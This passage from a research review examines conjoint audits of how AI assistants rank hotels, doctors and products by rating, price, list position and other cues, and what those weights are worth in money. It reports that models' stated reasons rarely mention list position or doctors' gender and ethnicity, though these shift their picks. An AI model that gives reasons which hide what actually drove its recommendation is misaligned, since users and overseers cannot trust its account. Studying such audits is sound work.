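which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With ten films, tau was 0.67, which means that reversing the list changed the order of about one pair in six. With 30 films it was 0.47, or more than one pair in four.

Their method, called RISE, asks the model for the single best item, removes it from the list and repeats the request until no items are left. This raised tau to 0.75 for ten films and 0.69 for 30. For books, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.65 with ten items and from 0.47 to 0.65 with 30. With ten items, the share of the user's favourites that made the top five rose from 72% to 76% for films but fell from 78% to 72% for books, so more consistent rankings were not always better. The method also needs about one request per item.

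RISE is of little use to an assistant that recommends a single hotel, because its first step is to have the model read the whole list and pick the best item, which is what the models in the hotel audit did. The method that Bito and colleagues compared it with, which shuffles the list several times and combines the answers, is better suited to a single recommendation. Combining three shuffled runs raised the average agreement between rankings of 30 films from 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.78 for RISE. An assistant could ask the model about the same hotels in several random orders and recommend the one it picks most often. This takes several model calls instead of one, and it works only if the hotels' merits also affect the model's choice, since a model that always picks the first hotel would produce a random recommendation.

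Bito and colleagues also describe a method by Ma and colleagues that probes a model for its position preferences and then adjusts its output to compensate. The ACES results suggest that such a correction would need to be redone often. A correction for GPT-4.1 would have to penalize the first column, but the same penalty would make Claude's choices worse. A correction for the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash would have pushed the released version further towards the top row.

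## How is a signal's effect expressed as a price?

A hotel owner knows what an eco-certificate costs but can't easily tell whether a gain of 11.6 percentage points in recommendations is worth it. Conjoint audits randomize price along with the other signals, so researchers can express any signal's effect in money. A signal's *price-equivalent* is the price difference that would offset its effect on the model's choice.

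### Dividing by the effect of a dollar

The simplest conversion divides the signal's effect by the effect of one dollar. In the hotel audit, raising the price from $129 to $249 lowered a hotel's choice rate by 30.0 points, or 0.25 points per dollar. The first hotel in the list had an advantage of 2.93 points over the average of the other four, so its place was worth

$$\frac{2.93}{30.03 / 120} \approx \$11.70 \text{ a night.}$$

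A hotel listed first could charge about $11.70 more than it could further down the list and still be recommended as often. Baig and colleagues made the same calculation for every signal and each type of traveller.

| Dollars per night | All travellers | Business traveller | Budget family | Eco-minded couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | 126.4 | 152.8 | 98.2 | 135.2 |
| Eco-certification | 46.4 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 65.4 |
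| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | 33.2 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 34.9 |
| First place in the list | 11.7 | 18.8 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Chain instead of independent hotel | −7.1 | 0.7 | −5.3 | −16.5 |

A dollar figure can be high because the signal matters a lot or because price matters little. A large number of reviews is worth $40 when the user is a business traveller and $27 when the user is a family on a budget, but in both cases that is about a quarter of the value of a top rating. The amounts differ mainly because price counted for more for the family.

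The same problem affects the doctor audit. Gillani and Baig value a top rating at $157 a visit, but the figure is $366 for the patient who is new in town and $47 for the one without insurance. With neutral text instead of the patient descriptions, the fee effect roughly halves and the rating effect grows by 8.4 points, so the figure would be about $400.

Pooling the models can also mislead, because the pooled value of first place, $11.70, may not describe any model in the panel. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for most of the pooled advantage. If all the models were equally sensitive to price, first place would be worth about $104 for Gemini and an average of about $3 for the other eleven.

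### A straight line through a curve

Dividing by 0.25 points per dollar assumes that every dollar has the same effect. In the hotel audit, a hotel lost 21.4 points when its price rose from $129 to $189, but only 8.7 points when it rose another $60. First place is worth about $8 with the steeper slope and about $20 with the flatter one.

The $20 figure is probably too high because it divides the advantage of first place, averaged over all hotels, by a price effect that applies only to expensive ones. Hotels at $249 win only about 7% of the time, so a higher price can't take many more recommendations away from them. First place also can't add as many points to these hotels as it does to the average hotel.

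The two $60 price increases have much more similar effects when measured in odds than in percentage points. The first divides a hotel's odds of being chosen by about 3.2, and the second divides them by about 2.4. First place multiplies the odds by about 1.2. A rough calculation from the average choice rates makes first place worth between $9 and $12 a night, depending on which increase is used for the price slope.

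Large effects cause a different problem because their dollar values can exceed the range of prices in the experiment. The top rating's $126 is slightly more than the $120 between the cheapest and most expensive hotels, so the audit supports the claim that a top rating offsets at least $120, and the other $6 is a small extrapolation. The extrapolation is much larger for doctors, whose fees ran from $90 to $190. That whole $100 offsets only 20.0 of the 31.4 points that a top rating adds. If fees above $190 had the same effect per dollar as those between $140 and $190, the rating would be worth about $200 instead of $157. The $366 for the patient who is new in town is almost four times the range tested, so it mainly shows that the fee hardly mattered for that patient.

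Both audits calculated price-equivalents only if the choice rate fell with each increase in price. This check would catch a model that preferred expensive hotels, but it doesn't test whether the choice rate falls in a straight line as price rises.

### What the confidence intervals cover

The signal's effect and the price effect are both estimates, so their ratio is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues measured this uncertainty with a simulation method that Itzhak Krinsky and Leslie Robb published in 1986. They used the regression's coefficient estimates, standard errors and the correlations between the estimates to draw 10,000 plausible sets of coefficients, then calculated the price-equivalent for each set. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which runs from $8.60 to $14.90 for first place.

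This interval covers only the sampling error in the coefficients. It is calculated assuming that price has a linear effect, and the $8 and $20 estimates from the two separate slopes both fall outside the interval. It also doesn't account for how the result might change with different models, travellers or price levels. For the patient who is new in town, the interval for a top rating is $322 to $425, which is above every fee the researchers tested.

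### Prices as percentages

A dollar means more on a tube of toothpaste than on a washing machine. The mock store built by Allouah and colleagues sold both, so their logit uses the logarithm of the price, which makes a given percentage change in price equally important for every product. A rating increase of 0.1 then offsets a price increase of

$$e^{\,0.1\,\beta_r / |\beta_p|} - 1,$$

where *β*ᵣ is the rating coefficient and *β*ₚ the price coefficient. For Gemini 2.5 Flash these are about 5.4 and −2.2, which gives 28%. The product with the better rating could cost 28% more and be just as likely to win. That is $1.40 on a $5 toothpaste and $140 on a $500 washing machine. The table shows the approximate price increases that would offset this and two other advantages, calculated from the study's estimates.

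| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 higher | 37% | 70% | 28% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 95% | 65% | 135% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 115% | 95% | 17% |

The largest figures need the same caution as the doctors' ratings. The store usually changed a product's price by less than about a third, so the claim that a badge makes up for more than double the price assumes the formula holds far outside that range. Even the smaller figures don't apply to nearly identical products, where a 1% discount can determine the choice.

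### Raising the price until the choice changes

Buecheler and colleagues measured price-equivalents more directly. They used matched pairs of headphones or coffee machines in which one product had an added sentence, the cue. Starting from equal prices, they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above its rival's, until the model picked it only half the time. The cue's price-equivalent is the premium at that point. For example, if the model picks the product 53% of the time at a 12% premium and 33% of the time at an 18% premium, a straight line between these points crosses 50% at a premium of 12.9%.

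The researchers asked about each pair of products 24 times at each of eight premiums. Each product carried the cue in half of these trials and appeared first in half. With six pairs, a typical cue took 1,152 trials. The whole audit used 113,472 trials across seven models and the two product categories.

The price increase helps distinguish strong signals, because choice rates can't go above 100%. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the headphones with a sentence about a printed serial number, which is no reason to buy them, 99% of the time and those with a strong best-seller claim 100% of the time. An audit using only those rates would rate the two sentences as about equally powerful. The table shows GPT-4o's results for headphones.

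| Sentence added to one product | Picked at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| The same sentence, with a neutral one added to the rival | at least 95% | 10.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
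| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

The first six rows all win at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents range from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $28 on a $130 pair of headphones. A cue's price-equivalent also depends on its relevance to the product. On a coffee machine, a recommendation by coffee experts was worth 21.6% of the price, and one by audio experts was worth 1.9%.

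Ranking signals by price-equivalent can reverse their order by choice rate. At equal prices, the sentence about low stock gets a product chosen far more often than "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" does, but a small premium cancels its advantage. The advantage of "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is smaller but shrinks much more slowly as the price rises. This slow decline also makes its price-equivalent less certain, because a small change in the choice rate greatly changes the premium that cancels the advantage.

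These percentages are much less precise than one might expect from 113,472 trials, because each category had only six pairs of products. The strong best-seller claim was worth 10% for one pair of headphones and more than 26% for another. Its pooled value also ranged from 10% to 18% across four wordings of the question. Buecheler and colleagues advise readers to trust the rankings and rough sizes rather than the exact figures.

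### Pricing position, and models that ignore price

The same method can express the effect of list position as a price. Buecheler and colleagues showed models two identical products without any cue and measured how much more the first-listed product could cost before the model picked it only half the time. The table compares this amount with those for two of the cues. Its first column shows how often each model picked the more expensive of two identical products when the price difference was 10%.

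| | Picks the one costing 10% more | First place | Recommended by experts | #1 best-seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 80% | 1.9% | over 110% |

These models' position bias would look the same if it were measured by choice rate at equal prices, but a price difference of 1% to 3% overcame it in four of them.

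Nova Micro barely responds to price, and it kept favouring the best-seller at more than double its rival's price. If a model ignores prices, even a modest advantage can outlast a price increase, so this result doesn't show that the best-seller claim is extraordinarily persuasive. Such a model's choice rate may also cross 50% by chance. The estimate of 1.9% for the expert recommendation has an interval from 1.7% to 26%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore leave models like this out of the ranking and recommend always testing price sensitivity without a cue.

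The researchers also attribute Claude Sonnet's low figure for the expert recommendation to its strong response to price, but that can't explain the gap with GPT-4o, which responded just as strongly in the test without a cue. The recommendation probably had less influence on Claude to begin with, since Claude picked the recommended headphones only 75% of the time at equal prices, compared with 100% for GPT-4o.

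### Matching results from separate experiments

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, estimated price-equivalents without setting the cue against the price in the same trial. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a skincare product from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and a product with the same specifications from a fictional brand. The models picked the fictional brand about 4% of the time. When its description claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a clinical trial had proved it effective, the rate rose to 73.3%.

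A separate experiment gave the fictional brand a discount instead. The models picked it 66.8% of the time at one discount and 79.0% at the next. The reported results imply that these discounts were about 10% and 20%, so the discount that matches the claim is

$$10 + 10 \times \frac{73.3 - 66.8}{79.0 - 66.8} \approx 15.3\%.$$

By the same method, the claim is equivalent to an extra 0.17 rating points or 1.92 times as many reviews.

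The 15.3% is much less certain than it looks. Increasing the discount beyond the smallest one had little effect on the choice rate, which reached only 81.5% at the largest discount. The 95% interval for the claim's choice rate is 58.9% to 86.7%. The lower end matches a discount of about 9%, but the upper end is above the choice rate for any discount tested. The average also hides large differences between models, since Claude chose the option with the claim 55% of the time and Gemini 99%.

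Chu and Hou also estimate that the fictional brand needs a 7.3% discount to win half the time. This expresses the famous name's effect as a price, and here the name and the discount did compete in the same trial. But the study tested nothing between no discount and about 10%, so the true threshold could be anywhere in that range.

### What would a model pay for a harbour view?

Economists use similar ratios to estimate people's *willingness to pay*, the most a buyer would give up to get something. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models. They combined six room features and five prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (about US$210 to US$420), into 480 hotel rooms, which they arranged into 240 pairs. Each model chose one room from each pair on a user's behalf. The researchers fitted a logit and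 divided each feature's coefficient by the price coefficient. The table compares some of the results with those from Masiero, Heo and Pan's 2015 study of hotel guests.

| HK$ per night | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
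| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The models valued the view less than people did, and valued club access and free cancellation much more. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant from the club's description cut the club's value roughly in half. Praising the view at greater length about doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

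Some of these amounts are also imprecise because each model made only 240 choices. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the rooms in each pair, GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193. The excess for club access and cancellation is more reliable because it appeared in all three models in both orders.

The formula stopped giving meaningful values when the researchers described the user. When the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, the estimated value of club access was HK$92,562 a night (about US$12,000), or 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Price reasonably had little effect on Gemini's choices in this case, and dividing by a tiny price coefficient produced a huge amount. When the prompt also listed three past choices of the more expensive room, Gemini began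 to favour higher prices, and the formula gave every feature a negative value. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so there was no trade-off to estimate.

### Why this is not willingness to pay

A person's willingness to pay HK$437 for club access measures how much other spending they would give up for it, so it depends on their income and on what else the money could buy. A language model has no income and gives up nothing when it picks the more expensive room. The user would pay, but in most of these experiments the prompt describes the user in a sentence or two and states no budget, and the user has no way to object.

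A model may also treat a high price as a sign of quality, as Gemini may have done for the business traveller. The price-equivalent then reflects both how much the model avoids spending the user's money and what it infers from the price.

A choice rate of 50% also doesn't mean that the model considers two products equally good, since it can come from always picking the first one. Buecheler and colleagues avoid the term "willingness to pay" for these reasons. Reusens and colleagues keep it, but they use the human amounts only as a familiar scale, not as the right answer.

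The distinction matters most when the amounts sound like valuations. Gillani and Baig calculate that a female name is worth $12.50 a visit to a doctor, meaning that a doctor with a male name would, on average, have to charge about $12.50 less to get as many recommendations from these models. The figure is not an extra amount that any patient in the study offered to pay to see a woman.

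## Do the weights hold for other prompts, newer models and live assistants?

A hotel can use an audit's weights only if they still apply when travellers word their requests differently, when a company updates its model, and when an assistant searches for its own candidates. The main weights hardly change when auditors reword a request, but they can change a lot when the request adds information about the user. Model updates have also shifted some weights, in one case within two months. Live assistants search for candidates before choosing one, and a good rating may matter much less in that search.

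### New wording and new information

Baig and colleagues used nine wordings of the request, and the weights barely differed between them. The standard deviation across wordings was 1.48 percentage points for the effect of a top rating and 1.10 for the effect of the highest price. Much of this variation is probably chance, because each wording appeared with only a ninth of the choice sets. That makes the standard error of these effects about 1.1 points for a single wording, compared with about 0.36 for all nine combined. The price effects varied no more than chance alone would produce, and the rating effects only slightly more.

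Formatting mattered just as little. Presenting the hotels as snippets from a fictitious review site changed no effect by more than 1.3 points, and asking for the reason before the choice changed none by more than 0.8. The researchers also reversed the order of the lines in each listing to check whether the rating counts for so much because it comes before the other signals. They give no figures for this test in the hotel audit, but in the doctor audit it changed the main effects by at most a few points.

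These variants all give the model the same information. When Gillani and Baig replaced the patient descriptions with neutral text, the effect of a top rating rose by 8.4 points and the effect of the fee fell by 9.7 points. We would expect largely this result from removing the uninsured patient, because with neutral text the rating had 3.9 times the effect of the fee, close to the ratio for the patient who was new in town.

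A single sentence in the prompt can have an even larger effect. Allouah and colleagues compared two prompts for their shopping agent. Both told it to ignore position, but only one added that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows the price increase that would offset each advantage, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Without the sentence | With "The user is price sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
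| Rating 0.1 higher: Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 4% |
| Rating 0.1 higher: GPT-4.1 | 68% | 5% |
| Rating 0.1 higher: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 2% |
| "Overall Pick" badge: Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge: GPT-4.1 | 39% | 1% |
| "Overall Pick" badge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 107% | 4% |

The sentence cut the value of a better rating by a factor of ten or more and almost eliminated the value of the store's endorsement. A sensible assistant should respond to such a sentence, though perhaps not this strongly. For sellers, this means a weight describes how a model advises a particular kind of user.

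### Token noise

Nine natural paraphrases are a mild test. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, made changes that no reader would consider meaningful. One question asked models to choose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's chance of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's chance from 92% to 59%. Mohammadi picked these two cases to illustrate the problem, so they may not be typical.

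To find out how much of an answer comes from the products and how much from the rest of the prompt, Mohammadi used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The method starts from a prompt in which a placeholder stands in for every word, then restores the words one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change it causes, averaged over every order in which the words could return:

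$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,f(\text{words before } i,\ \text{plus } i) - f(\text{words before } i)\,\big].$$

Here *n* is the number of words and *f* is the log-odds that the model answers "A". Suppose a prompt has two words, "costs" and "$200". The log-odds are 0 with neither word or with "costs" alone, 0.2 with "$200" alone and 1 with both. "$200" adds 0.2 if it is added back first and 1 if it is added back second, so its credit is the average, 0.6. "Costs" adds 0 if it is first and 0.8 if it is second, so its credit is 0.4. The two credits sum to 1, the total change in log-odds.

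Mohammadi applied this to four open-weight models answering questions about flights, hotels and smartphones. On the flight questions, the median share of credit given to prices and travel times ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. In one of Muse Glimmer's answers, the most influential part of the prompt was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B.

These shares are easy to misread because labels and instructions get credit for making a usable answer possible at all. An audit measures how much the choice changes when only the price changes, and that effect can be large even if the price gets little Shapley credit. In the flight question, removing one price or travel time from the complete prompt changed the answer several times as much as its Shapley value would suggest. The share also depends on how the analyst divides the prompt, and it rises when several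 words count as one piece.

More importantly for audits, Mohammadi also found that the effect of a single word can depend on the rest of the prompt. Writing that a flight "costs only $200" should make the price look more attractive, and with the original wording it did for Muse Glimmer. Across 1,024 slightly different versions of the question, however, adding "only" made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 and less likely in 429, and it had no effect in 248. A researcher who tested a single version could have reported any of these results.

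Ratings and prices are unlikely to reverse in this way, since they had similar effects in every wording and format of the hotel audit. Small effects are more likely to reverse, especially in audits that use a single prompt. Baig and colleagues report that no signal's effect had a standard deviation above 1.5 points across their nine wordings, which is reassuring even for the minor signals. But that figure pools twelve models, and wording effects that differ between models could cancel out.

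Mohammadi's results also cast doubt on whether any prompt is neutral. One sentence saying only that the respondent was a consumer lowered Gemma 4 12B's chance of choosing the cheaper flight from 92% to about half. The neutral text in the doctor audit is also just one possible prompt, so the weights measured with it need not be the model's "true" weights.

### Different questions about the same preference

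A model can also give conflicting answers when the question changes from choosing an option to putting a value on it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. In one, the models estimated the most the user would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. In the other, they saw two offers with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

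The answers should be consistent with each other. If the user would pay up to $300 for a room that costs $200 and up to $250 for a second room that costs $180, the first room is worth $100 more than its price and the second is worth $70 more. The second room would therefore have to become $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. Ford and colleagues also checked whether a direct comparison of two offers matched the sum of the comparisons that linked them through other offers.

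They found large inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. Because they averaged repeated answers, random variation between replies can't explain the mismatch. Their test assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which isn't exactly true of every buyer. Even so, asking a model for a dollar value is no substitute for estimating one from its choices, and the price-equivalents from a choice audit may not predict the same model's answer when a user asks what a hotel is worth.

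### What a prompt leaves unsaid

Models also fill in details that a prompt omits, and changing a price can change what they fill in. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products. Each prompt gave one product at one price, from zero to twice the usual amount. Among 991 Americans asked similar questions, demand fell as the price rose. The model's simulated demand rose at first and then fell, even with the price of zero excluded.

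To see why, they had the model fill in missing facts. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, what rival products cost and how long the product would keep. Raising the price in a prompt therefore changes other details of the imagined purchase too, and may imply a shop where everything is more expensive.

Stating the missing facts can lead the model to give them too much weight. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included a competing price, simulated shoppers bought Coke if it cost no more than its rival and otherwise refused, whereas real shoppers often pay little attention to such comparisons. Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model that the price had been drawn at random and asked it to predict a customer's answer. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. The method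 suits simulations of people but not audits, because real users don't tell their assistant that the prices are random.

Unstated assumptions should affect conjoint audits less because the prompt shows all the options together. The model doesn't have to infer the rivals' prices, and any assumption about the city or the season applies equally to all five hotels. It can still make assumptions about a particular hotel, for example that a $249 room is larger than a $129 one. The measured price effect includes the effect of such assumptions, so it might be stronger if every listing stated its room size.

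A short listing may also make minor details too prominent, as happened with the competing price in the Coca-Cola prompt. Gui and Toubia cite Bedi and Reibstein's argument that conjoint experiments with people overstate the importance of minor features because they appear beside major ones. This could partly explain the large effect of eco-certification in the hotel audit, where the label was one line of a very short listing. An auditor could test this by adding a dozen ordinary amenities to every hotel's listing and checking whether the label's effect shrinks.

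### Updates and newer models

The update that reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's row preference in the ACES store also changed which products it chose most often, although Allouah and colleagues kept the catalogue the same. The most popular office lamp was a TORCHSTAR before the update and a SUNMORY after it. A Fitbit Versa watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a Kenmore washing machine lost 26.

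The released model's response to the "Overall Pick" badge later changed, as did its response to position. In August 2025, the badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 43%. The late-September estimates imply an increase from 10% to 50%. The difference is almost three standard errors, so it is probably real. The badge's effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed.

The main effects have been more consistent in direction than in size. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the hotel audit, favoured high ratings and low prices, as the older models did. The doctor audit's pilot allows a rough comparison of effect sizes. The table shows how often each kind of doctor was chosen in the pilot and in the main panel, with the main panel's rates calculated from its pooled effects.

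| | Main panel of seven mostly small models | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 3.9 | 7% | 0–1% |
| Rating of 4.7 | 38% | 39–43% |
| Fee of $90 | 31% | 35–37% |
| Fee of $190 | 11% | 5–8% |
| 12 reviews | 16% | 5–11% |
| 400 reviews | 24% | 29–34% |
| Latest review 11 months old | 18% | 14–15% |
| Latest review 3 days old | 22% | 26–27% |

The Claude models almost never chose a doctor with a low rating, and they seem to respond more strongly to the number and age of the reviews. The difference for review age is the least certain, because with only 50 choice sets the standard error of the gap between recent and old reviews is about five points. Gillani and Baig also ran the pilot inside Claude Code, a programming tool that adds its own instructions to the model, instead of sending the prompts directly.

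Gillani and Baig fitted a logit to each model's 50 pilot choices, predicted its picks in all 3,024 sets, and stored the predictions before running the full audit on any of these models. If the predictions prove accurate, auditors could check each new model with a small pilot instead of a full audit. Gillani and Baig had not yet been able to test the predictions when they published the audit.

### Models that don't fit the format

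*PriceBench* got usable choices from DeepSeek-R1 7B, the reasoning model that hit its output limit in the doctor audit, by requiring a single-letter answer with no reasoning first. But this changes what the audit measures, because users of a reasoning model get the answer it reaches after reasoning.

The hotel audit has a related limitation, because it capped replies at 220 tokens, roughly 150 words. When it asked models to give the reason before the choice, it allowed only one or two sentences, so the tiny shifts it found don't show whether several pages of reasoning would change the weights. Researchers could test this by running the same choice sets on one model with reasoning switched on and off.

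Strict formats can also exclude individual answers. In the doctor audit, a Mistral model gave unusable replies to 32% of the repeated questions and 14% of the requests for a top three, though it never failed in the main experiment. Gillani and Baig found no link between failures and the content of the listings, so the missing answers probably didn't distort the weights. Leaving out a whole class of models is a bigger problem, because no statistical correction can recover how those models would have chosen.

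### Restaurants that assistants never mention

Conjoint audits give the assistant a set of candidates, but a live assistant has to find its own. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) studied this using a census of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Over seven days, the study put 96 different requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, with web search enabled, and collected 2,208 answers. A typical request came from a remote worker who wanted a quiet café with good wifi.

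The assistants never recommended at least 85.6% of the venues. Even among those with 50 or more ratings, the figure was 72.6%. Pitenin compared named and unnamed venues, adjusting for other recorded features. The odds of being named were 1.92 times as high for venues with their own website and 1.54 times as high for those with listed price information. Venues with more reviews and more mentions on other websites also had better odds. A higher rating was not significantly associated with being named (odds ratio 0.89). Among the named venues, however, a higher rating raised the odds of coming first by a factor of 1.17.

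Pitenin concludes that documentation gets a venue into the answer and the rating then helps decide its rank, which would reconcile the census with the hotel audit. This is plausible, but the census recorded only final answers, so it can't confirm it. An assistant may have found a restaurant, compared it with others and left it out. Being named therefore depends on both search and selection, and if selection played a large part, the missing rating effect would conflict with the hotel audit. Logs of the search results each assistant read would settle the question.

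The results also show associations, not causal effects. A restaurant with a website may be better run or better known in ways the data don't record, so building a website might help less than the odds ratio suggests. The results also depend on data cleaning. Being listed in the Foursquare directory at first seemed to multiply a venue's odds by 1.70, but after Pitenin corrected errors in matching names to venues, the factor fell to 0.84 and was no longer significant. The study had a public plan made in advance, but Norly, the company that funded and conducted it, has a commercial interest in the subject.

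The answers varied between assistants and between runs. Any two assistants shared roughly 10 to 14 of their 20 most recommended venues. Answers two weeks apart differed about as much as answers on the same day. A restaurant therefore learns very little from checking its visibility once, but an average over many requests should hold for at least two weeks. The assistants almost never invented a venue, but they recommended permanently closed ones 93 times. A conjoint audit can't detect this kind of error because every hotel in it is available by design.

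The tests used the companies' programming interfaces, not their consumer apps, and Claude could search only twice per request. The apps may add other instructions, search more widely or use stored information about the user.

### Brands that come from memory

An assistant that answers without searching has to draw its candidates from what it learned in training. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) switched off web search and repeatedly asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to recommend products such as cordless drills and hiking jackets. They listed the competing brands largely from market data, so they could also count the brands the models left out.

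They measured the share of answers that include a brand and the brand's mean reciprocal rank. The latter gives a brand 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 0 if it is missing, then averages over all answers. Mean reciprocal rank alone can't show whether a brand is included often or ranked highly. A brand that comes first in 30% of answers and is missing from the rest scores 0.30, and so does a brand that comes third in 90% of them, although the second is included three times as often.

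The models left out many established brands. A brand's prominence in their answers was only weakly related to conventional measures of popularity and more closely related to how often people searched for it and discussed it online. Different brands appeared when prompts described what the user needed, and some of the missing brands appeared when prompts mentioned their distinctive selling points. The models therefore had information about these brands that an ordinary request didn't bring out.

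Some preferences persist whoever is asking. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 open questions to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on behalf of users with different priorities, such as saving money or protecting the environment. GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American brands and places for all kinds of user, while DeepSeek was more balanced. A user's priorities may therefore change which brand a model names without changing the country that brand tends to come from.

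### From a selection weight to a live recommendation

For an assistant that finds its own candidates and recommends one, the chance of a recommendation is a product:

$$P(\text{recommended}) = P(\text{in the candidate set}) \times P(\text{picked} \mid \text{in the candidate set}).$$

The hotel audit estimates only the second factor. Suppose a hotel rated 4.3 gets into the candidate set for 10% of relevant requests. At the audit's choice rates, the assistant recommends it in 1.6% of all relevant requests. Raising its rating to 4.7 increases this to 3.8%, while getting into twice as many candidate sets at the old rating increases it to 3.2%.

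The audit's weights can predict the relative gain from a better rating, in this case from 1.6% to 3.8%, if the model, the users and the competing hotels resemble those in the experiment and the rating doesn't affect the search. They can't predict how many recommendations the hotel will get. If the search tool favours well-rated hotels, the gain could be larger than the audit implies. If the tool returns only hotels rated 4.7, the rating determines which hotels it returns but can't affect the final choice among them, which then depends on price and the other signals.

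## Do the reasons an assistant gives match its measured weights?

The reasons models give roughly match the measured weights, and they match best for the signals that matter most. Models usually mention ratings and prices, which do drive their picks. They almost never mention list position or a doctor's gender or ethnicity, which have smaller effects. In tests of single choices, the factor a model names as most important is often not the one that best explains the choice, although the match is much better when one factor clearly dominates.

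### Reasons for picking hotels and doctors

Baig and colleagues used a dictionary of keywords to code the 35,223 usable reasons from the hotel audit. A reason that mentions a hotel's excellent rating and fair price counts as one mention of each. Coding by a language model from outside the panel produced the same order of signals. The researchers then compared each signal's *mention share*, the percentage of a model's reasons that mention it, with its importance share.

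One reason can name several signals, so mention shares can add up to more than 100%, while importance shares add up to exactly 100%. For this reason, the researchers compared ranks, using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here *n* is the number of signals and *d* is the difference between a signal's rank by mentions and its rank by weight. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69.

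A correlation of this size can occur even when the stated ranking contains large errors. Suppose a model ranks the eight signals in the order of their pooled weights, except that it moves chain membership from sixth place to third and list position from fifth to last. The squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/504, or 0.74. That is above the median, even though the model's ranking hides the effect of list position and greatly overstates the effect of chain membership.

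Gillani and Baig coded 21,143 reasons from the doctor audit in a similar way. The table shows the mention rates from both papers.

| | Importance share | Share of reasons that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels: number of reviews | 9.4% | "rarely" (no figure given) |
| Hotels: list position | 4.1% | at most 0.7% |
| Hotels: chain or independent | 2.0% | up to 55%, depending on the model |
| Doctors: patient rating | 37.7% | 57–91% |
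| Doctors: visit fee | 24.1% | 42–56% |
| Doctors: list position | 8.2% | at most 4% |
| Doctors: ethnicity (from the name) | 3.5% | at most 0.03% |
| Doctors: gender (from the name) | 3.0% | at most 0.03% |

In the hotel audit, at most 0.7% of stated reasons mentioned position, and this limit seems to apply to every model, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini picked the first hotel about 41% of the time, instead of the 20% expected if position had no effect, so position changed at least one in five of its recommendations.

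The figure for hotel chains is less clear because the 55% comes from a single model, while the 2.0% is the average for the whole panel. That model may have given chains more weight than the others did.

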